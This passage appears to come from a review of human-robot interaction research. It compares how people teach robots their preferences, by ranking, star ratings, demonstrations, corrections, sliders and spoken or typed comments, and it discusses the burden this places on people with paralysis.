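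### Ranking voices and facial expressions

In *EmojiVoice* (2025), 24 people had a scripted conversation with a robot in each of three voices, then ranked the voices. Sixteen talked with Pepper and eight with Miroka, and they knew researchers were controlling the robot. The expressive "Emoji" voice and a consistently pleasant voice both made a better social impression than a neutral one, but participants chose the pleasant voice as their favorite significantly more often than the expressive one. The robot didn't learn from the rankings, but the study shows that people can rank versions of a social behavior after experiencing them in conversation.

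In research on robot faces, participants more often just watch the robot. *HAPI* (2025) trained a network on people's preferences between facial expressions and checked the results with online surveys. In *Emo-H2A* (2026), 20 people read sentences and watched silent videos of a robot's face. They identified the emotion correctly 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for expressions that experts had adjusted by hand. Recognition is a partial substitute for task success, but it doesn't show whether people want a robot to use the expression with them.

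The participants also chose among three videos for sentences whose emotion changed partway through. They picked an expression that changed with the sentence 83.5 percent of the time, a version with the expressions in shuffled order 11.5 percent of the time, and a fixed expression 5 percent of the time. Their choices depended on when each expression appeared, which a ranking of isolated expressions could not have shown.

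### Does an easy ranking lead to a good conversation?

The main studies differ in what people compared and whether a robot was there.

| Study | What people compared | Physical robot | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Simulated clips | Only in the later walking test | Final behavior |
| Keselman and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated paths | None | Final behavior |
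| Schneider and Kummert, 2017 | Names of exercises | Present for 17 of 53 people | Usability and learned ranking |
| Exercise follow-up, 2021 | Exercises done with the robot | Present throughout | Usability, learned ranking and opinions of the robot |
| Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025 | Videos, sounds and head movements | Present while the first group designed signals | Quality of the features |

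None of these studies had people rank a robot's gestures and then reported how well the learned gestures suited those people in conversation. The Blossom study measured ease of use but didn't include a conversation. The handshake study came closer to a real interaction, but a handshake lasts only a few seconds.

The evidence from manipulation studies is stronger, because some of them measured how accurately the robot learned an assigned preference. A similar test for gestures would be harder to design, because instructions such as "be friendly" don't translate into exact preference weights.

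There is therefore no direct evidence that a gesture people find easy to rank will suit them in conversation. A person may easily pick the best of three nods because the other two are terrible. Ranking single gestures would not show whether that nod comes too late after a sentence, distracts the person from what the robot is talking about, or becomes irritating the tenth time.

Ranking may still help to rule out bad gestures. A nod that looks jerky to someone watching will probably look jerky during a conversation too, and Wang and colleagues' participants rated naturalness similarly whether or not they had come close to the robot. A study like *EmojiVoice*, which tested voices, could test whether the remaining gestures suit the person. People would rank gestures, then talk with the robot several times without knowing whether it was using their favorite or one they had ranked lower. If they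 still preferred their original favorite after a week of conversations, the ranking would have captured more than a first impression.

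## Rankings compared with ratings, demonstrations and language

Most of the studies so far compared ways of choosing the options that people rank, so they can't show whether ranking is easier than scoring each motion, guiding the arm by hand, moving a slider or saying what should change. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, found little discussion of how such types of feedback compare.

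*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four ways of teaching a machine with 144 online participants. Half captioned images and half taught a simulated lunar lander. The lander group flew the lander themselves with four keys, gave recorded landings a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two landings, and marked the best part of a landing with a slider. They answered five questions of each type. They also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and their reaction times were used to gauge how much attention the teaching took, because people react more slowly when a task is more demanding.

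Marking the best part was the most mentally demanding and least usable way to teach in both tasks. Demonstrations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down were the least demanding and most usable, and choosing between two options fell in between. Demonstrations were therefore less demanding than comparisons, even though a demonstration allows a choice of four keys at every moment and a comparison has only two possible answers. Koppol and colleagues had expected mental load to rise with the number of possible answers.

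Flying a lander with four keys is different from pushing a seven-joint arm, so the result may not apply to physical demonstrations. Participants also all had the same goal, to land upright between two flags, which made the meaning of a thumbs-up clear. In a handover task, someone could give a thumbs-up to two motions they like, and the robot wouldn't learn which one they prefer.

### Stars or pairs

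Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, compared star ratings with pairwise choices on a physical robot at Bielefeld University. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 m tall, learned to swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. It started from one unsuccessful swing, which an experimenter had demonstrated by guiding its arm.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people with little experience of robots to one of two groups. One group watched one swing at a time and gave it one to five stars. The other group watched two swings and picked the better one. Teaching ended when the robot had caught the ball five times in a row or made 80 swings.

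The robot learned faster from ranked pairs than from star ratings. On average, it first caught the ball on swing 19 with pairs and on swing 36 with stars (p < .01). Teaching took about seven minutes in both groups.

The groups did not differ significantly on any questionnaire about their experience, including those on workload, usability and enjoyment. On a five-point scale, workload averaged 2.06 with pairs and 1.91 with stars (p = .70). People in the pairs group rated the robot's success slightly lower (3.73 compared with 4.18, p = .14), although their robots had learned faster. Each person used only one system and so had nothing to compare it with. With about 15 people per group, the study was also too small to detect anything but a large difference.

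The robot used a different search method for each group, which could have explained the faster learning. When people gave star ratings, the robot tried ten variations of its current swing and averaged them, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. When people compared pairs, it tried a random change and its exact opposite, then adopted whichever swing the person picked. It could therefore improve after two swings instead of ten.

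Hindemith and colleagues checked this by replacing the people with two cameras that measured how far the ball was from the cup. They ran each search method 30 times.

| Who judged the swings | Measure | Star method | Pairs method | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | First catch (swing number) | 36.0 | 18.9 | p < .01 |
| People | Share of swings that were catches | .18 | .30 | p < .05 |
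| Cameras | First catch (swing number) | 24.1 | 27.9 | p = .94 |
| Cameras | Share of swings that were catches | .25 | .19 | p < .05 |

With the cameras, the pairs method lost its advantage. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that the robot had learned faster from pairs because people are better at comparing swings than at rating them.

The follow-up rules out the explanation that the pairs method is simply better at searching. But the cameras gave the star method exact distances, while people could give it only one of five ratings. People may rate swings badly, or five levels may be too coarse for this method. Rounding the cameras' distances to five levels would have tested whether the scale was too coarse.

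The interviews suggest that rating itself was part of the problem. Many people in the star group said they first gave high ratings when the ball came close to the cup, but reserved them for catches once the robot had succeeded (ten people according to the text, six according to a table). Nobody in the pairs group reported changing their strategy. The star method compares ratings only within a batch of ten swings, so a change in standards between batches does little harm. But if someone's standards change mid-batch, a near miss at the start counts for more than an identical one at the end.

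Ten people in the pairs group thought they had made mistakes when choosing, compared with nine in the star group. Some in the pairs group said the two swings had looked too similar.

### Demonstrations and corrections

A person usually demonstrates a task by moving the robot's arm through the whole motion, and corrects the robot by pushing or pulling the arm during part of a motion it is performing by itself. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built a system that learns from demonstrations, corrections and rankings without needing an engineer to design features. It generates slightly altered versions of the motion a person has shown and trains a neural network to score the original higher. Rankings can train the same network because they also indicate that one motion should score higher than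 another.

In simulation, the robot learned better from demonstrations, corrections and preferences together than from any one or two of them (p < .05). Corrections alone led to lower regret than demonstrations or preferences alone. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing. The simulated person gave all the demonstrations at once, but could see what the robot had learned before making the next correction.

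Fifteen people then taught a seven-joint Franka arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from the person teaching it, and five to scoop and pour. Each person tried four learning methods, giving each one six pieces of feedback. The new method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. Two other methods learned from six demonstrations each, and the fourth learned from two demonstrations and four preferences.

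Participants rated the new method as the best learner (p < .05 against each of the others), and its final motions were generally closer to the intended task. But they did not rate any of the four methods as significantly easier to give feedback to than the others, even though one relied mostly on preferences and others required six demonstrations. They also did not report liking varied feedback significantly more after using the new method.

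This is weak evidence about the types of feedback, because the learning methods also differed. People may have found it hard to separate the effort of giving feedback from their frustration at watching a robot that had learned badly. Two of the methods, including the preference-based one, also took more than 15 minutes on average, compared with about 10 for the others.

Corrections are of little use when the robot's motion is far from what people want. The two methods that learned from demonstrations also let people correct part of a motion, but after two demonstrations the motion was still so far off that people chose to demonstrate the whole task again. On Jain and colleagues' checkout task, where the planner already produced complete motions, people made more corrections as the tasks got harder.

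Ranking requires much less physical effort than demonstrating. Merker and colleagues report an average physical demand of 3.8 for comparing clips and 31.7 for guiding an arm by hand. These figures come from separate groups of 12 people, but the gap is large and unsurprising. Even so, they describe the overall workload of hand guidance as low, perhaps because participants were under no time pressure and got no explicit feedback on their performance. For people with full use of their arms, giving a few demonstrations may not be much of a burden.

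A robot can also use demonstrations to get a rough idea of the task and comparisons to refine it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that a robot that chooses its queries by information gain learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations first as by collecting them last. Demonstrations help the robot choose better queries, but in the paper's model, answering queries first doesn't change the demonstrations people give.

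### Setting the style directly

Someone who knows how fast a car should drive might prefer to set the speed rather than judge examples. PECAN, the system by Nemlekar and colleagues, lets people do this without an engineer defining the settings. A neural network learns from demonstrations to separate the task, such as crossing an intersection, from the style, such as cautious or aggressive driving. People then pick a style by moving a slider or clicking a point in a square.

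In their driving study, where people had to match assigned speeds and following distances, Nemlekar and colleagues compared the square with pairwise choices selected by information gain. The table shows the results for the ten people who hadn't practiced and the ten who had. The two groups' numbers of attempts aren't comparable because the first row gives the total for two driving tasks and the third gives an average per target.

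| Participants | Measure | Clicking | Pairwise choices | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without practice | Attempts | 6.1 | 7.2 | p = .28 |
| Without practice | Would prefer to use it (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 | Not significant |
| With practice | Attempts | 2.1 | 3.9 | p < .01 |
| With practice | Would prefer to use it (1–7) | 5.7 | 2.1 | p < .01 |

People who practiced with the square usually tried two to four points in different areas to find out what the directions meant, then moved step by step toward the target. Nemlekar and colleagues saw no such strategy with pairwise choices. Some participants kept getting options that raised or lowered speed and distance together when they needed to raise one and lower the other. Participants ended up significantly farther from their targets with pairwise choices than with clicking, and 9 of the 10 preferred clicking.

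The assigned targets favored clicking because people could check the car's speed and distance against numbers and knew which way to go. Someone without a target in mind might learn more from seeing two examples. Some people without practice also preferred pairwise choices because they could "just observe and then decide on the preferred trajectory".

A slider also has to work the same way in every task. In another study, 14 people used PECAN's slider and one from an earlier learning method to set how far a real UR5 arm stayed from them while it handed over a plate, placed a cup and poured coffee. In the coffee task, where they couldn't preview the motion, they reached the assigned distance in fewer attempts with PECAN (p < .01), and 11 of the 14 preferred it. Five complained that the earlier method's slider was inconsistent across tasks.

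For PECAN, someone has to label demonstrations of every combination of extremes, such as fast and close or slow and far, and the number of combinations doubles with each added setting. Two settings have four combinations, and the six features that Dennler and colleagues used for Blossom's gestures would have 64. People would also have to search six dimensions, probably with several sliders whose effects they couldn't name.

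### Saying what should change

With comparative language, a person watches one motion and says how it should differ, for example "move farther from the stove". In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (2025), Hirota, Yang and colleagues trained neural networks to represent motions as points and sentences as directions in the same space. The algorithm starts at the point for the motion the person watched, moves in the direction of their comment, and treats the comment as a preference for the hypothetical motion at the new point over the one they saw.

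The algorithm also learns from which feature a person comments on. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked for a faster motion instead, so the distance to the stove probably matters more to them than speed. In the study with a real robot, people could comment on speed, distance from a pan, and success at picking up a spoon. If they can ask for more or less of each, they choose among six basic comments, so one comment can provide up to 2.6 bits of information. A full ranking of three motions can provide the same amount, but the person has to watch all three.

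Ten people tested typed comments against pairwise comparisons on a WidowX arm in a toy kitchen. Each person gave feedback 20 times with each method. Half the people started with comments and half with comparisons. After every five rounds, they rated the motion that the robot currently ranked highest on a scale from 1 to 5.

On the questionnaire, the average score was 23.9 percent higher for comments than for comparisons. Comments also took 11.3 percent less time per query. Hirota and colleagues report no significance test for either figure. They did test the ratings of the learned motions over the whole session, which were significantly higher with comments (p < .05). The number of people who were satisfied with each method varied by topic:

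| Satisfied with | Comments | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The convenience scores are the closest to a measure of ease, and they favor comparisons. People may find it easier to pick one of two motions than to put a complaint into words, yet still prefer the method that gets results sooner. Comments also saved only a modest amount of time, considering that people watched one motion per comment and two per comparison. Thinking of what to write and typing it evidently took up much of the time saved by watching fewer motions. Hirota and colleagues expect spoken comments to be faster.

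Two features of the design favored comments over comparisons. The same ten people had just used comments to improve the robot's motion in another study, so they had practiced only that method. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the result. The comparisons also used random pairs of motions, some nearly identical. The motions people commented on were random too. In a third study with ten people, choosing those motions by information gain improved the questionnaire scores by 8.3 percent but did not significantly improve the ratings of the learned motions.

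The robot also had to learn what the comments meant before anyone could use them. The researchers collected 321 trajectories of the kitchen task and paired them with 496 sentences, most of which a language model had written by rephrasing a short list. The method can't handle comments about objects that weren't in this training data. It also has trouble with requests such as "Be careful around that stove", which could mean moving more slowly or staying farther away.

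*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines spoken corrections with demonstrations. Its 12 participants, five of them new to robots, rated the method easier to use than two alternatives, but the differences were not significant.

### Free speech for people with paralysis

Repeated comparisons can be exhausting for people who have difficulty using their arms. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* therefore lets people react to a robot in their own words. Language models turn a remark such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into rules for when the robot should slow down.

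The study, from April 2026, had ten participants with partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and ALS. Seven were women, and the average age was 45. All had limited use of their arms. They watched videos of a Stretch 3, a mobile robot with one arm, fetching things in a kitchen and placing them near a user. They then used three methods to state their preferences for the robot's speed, distance and notifications.

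| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven parts of the task | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Judged every possible pair of configurations | Stopped at 30 min |
| Own words | Commented on the robot by speaking or typing | 6 min 16 s |

A complete set of comparisons would have required 153 answers. Participants gave about 41 before the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, about 44 seconds per answer, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

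Average workload was lower on every NASA-TLX rating when people used their own words than when they compared pairs. The abstract calls the reduction significant, but the results contain only averages and individual scores, with no significance test.

The comparison method was a weak baseline. Tung and colleagues' participants answered six comparisons per task, which would take about four and a half minutes at the same pace, though six might not have been enough for all three settings in every part of the task. The researchers argue that even well-chosen comparisons demand too much of people with severe impairments, but they didn't test this.

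The ordinary questionnaire did almost as well as free speech. It was two minutes faster, and participants reported slightly less effort and frustration on average, which the researchers attribute to one participant who was still tired from the comparisons. Free speech scored better on mental demand, physical demand and perceived performance. With only three settings and a few levels for each, people can choose what they want from a list. The researchers object that every new robot capability requires a new questionnaire, but a designer also has to list the settings and their levels before the language model can choose among them.

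### How the researchers checked the settings

A language model first sorts each remark by the type of need behind it, using a standard framework from occupational therapy. In pilot tests, skipping this step led to severe logical errors. The model then writes a default for each setting and exceptions to it, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the person's weaker side. It converts these rules into yes-or-no questions that the robot can follow. The system repeats this process ten times, and a second language model picks the version with the fewest structural faults, such as a question with no answer for one of the cases.

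Two experts found all 42 of the participants' rules in the final decision trees. Three occupational therapists, with an average of six years' experience, judged whether the settings were safe and matched what the participants had said. The therapists' ratings were high, and all three were within one point of each other in 90 percent of cases. The participants also reviewed the settings derived from their own remarks, and most found them appropriate and were willing to use the robot with those settings.

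But nobody saw the robot act on these settings. The participants knew it only from videos, in which it moved around by itself while a person controlled its arm remotely. Someone who approves of a medium distance as a setting might feel differently when the robot approaches their wheelchair. The researchers also couldn't compare the settings with those from the pairwise method, because nobody had finished the comparisons. The study therefore shows that speaking freely was less tiring than judging dozens of pairs, but it doesn't show that the robot behaved better as a result.

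### Ranking by gaze or breath

All ten participants could speak or type. Some people with more severe impairments can do neither, and speech recognition makes more mistakes when a condition has affected someone's speech. These people may rely on a gaze tracker or a sip-and-puff device, with which even a short description could take longer than several comparisons. The average participant in the paralysis study used 73 words, while a choice between two motions needs only one signal, such as a sip for the first and a puff for the second.

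Ranking three motions doesn't have to be much harder. The person could pick the best motion and then the better of the remaining two, instead of dragging boxes into order. These two selections give the robot the same information as the full order. The robot could play all the motions automatically, so the person would only need to send a signal to choose a motion or see one again.

Using gaze to choose is difficult because people also need their eyes to watch the robot. The system has to distinguish watching from choosing, for instance by accepting choices only after all the motions have ended. If people choose by looking at a box for a second or two, the system will also record some accidental choices.

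The usual choice model handles such slips badly because it treats mistakes as likely mainly when two options have similar rewards. Someone selecting by breath or gaze can slip on an easy question too. In the earlier example of a person who cares only about clearance, one choice between the slow, wide arc and the fast, close handover moves the odds from even to 88 to 12. If the person selects the wrong option by accident, the odds move equally far the wrong way. A model that allows for one slip in every ten selections would move them only to 80 to 20. The robot is then more cautious, but it has to ask more questions.

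Fatigue limits how many of those extra questions people can answer. The people in the paralysis study who compared pairs for half an hour got very tired, even though they used their normal input methods. Someone who needs several seconds of effort for each signal might tire sooner. No study has yet measured how many comparisons people can answer by gaze or breath before their answers become less reliable, so a robot for these users should let them pause and continue another day.

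### When ranking has the advantage

All the results in favor of clicking and language involve preferences that are easy to name. PECAN's preferences were about a car's speed and following distance, Hirota and colleagues' robot arm had to avoid a pan, and the kitchen robot had three settings that fit in a questionnaire. When people can say "slower", it makes little sense to have them work out from pairs of motions how to get a slower one.

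It's much harder to specify how Blossom should tilt its head to look sad, or which combination of step length and pelvis angle will make an exoskeleton feel comfortable, but people can still recognize a good gesture or gait when they see or feel it. None of these studies compared ranking with language or sliders for such behaviors, so ranking's advantage here is plausible but untested.

Ranking also requires no skill at controlling the robot. Someone who cannot perform the cup-and-ball trick can still see which swing came closer to succeeding.

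A choice is also easier for the robot to interpret than a sentence, because the robot has an exact record of which motions the person saw and which one they picked. Participants in Merker and colleagues' study disagreed about what "distance to the laptop" meant, even when the robot used the phrase. But a sentence can explain the person's reason for preferring a motion, which a choice doesn't reveal.

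A robot could switch between types of feedback based on what it still needs to learn. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a rule that weighs what the robot would gain from asking for a preference or a demonstration against the burden of each request. The designer has to assign a number to that burden, and the number would have to differ from person to person. A demonstration that takes a student half a minute may be impossible for someone who can't grip the arm, and a typed comment may take a person using a gaze tracker more effort than five comparisons.
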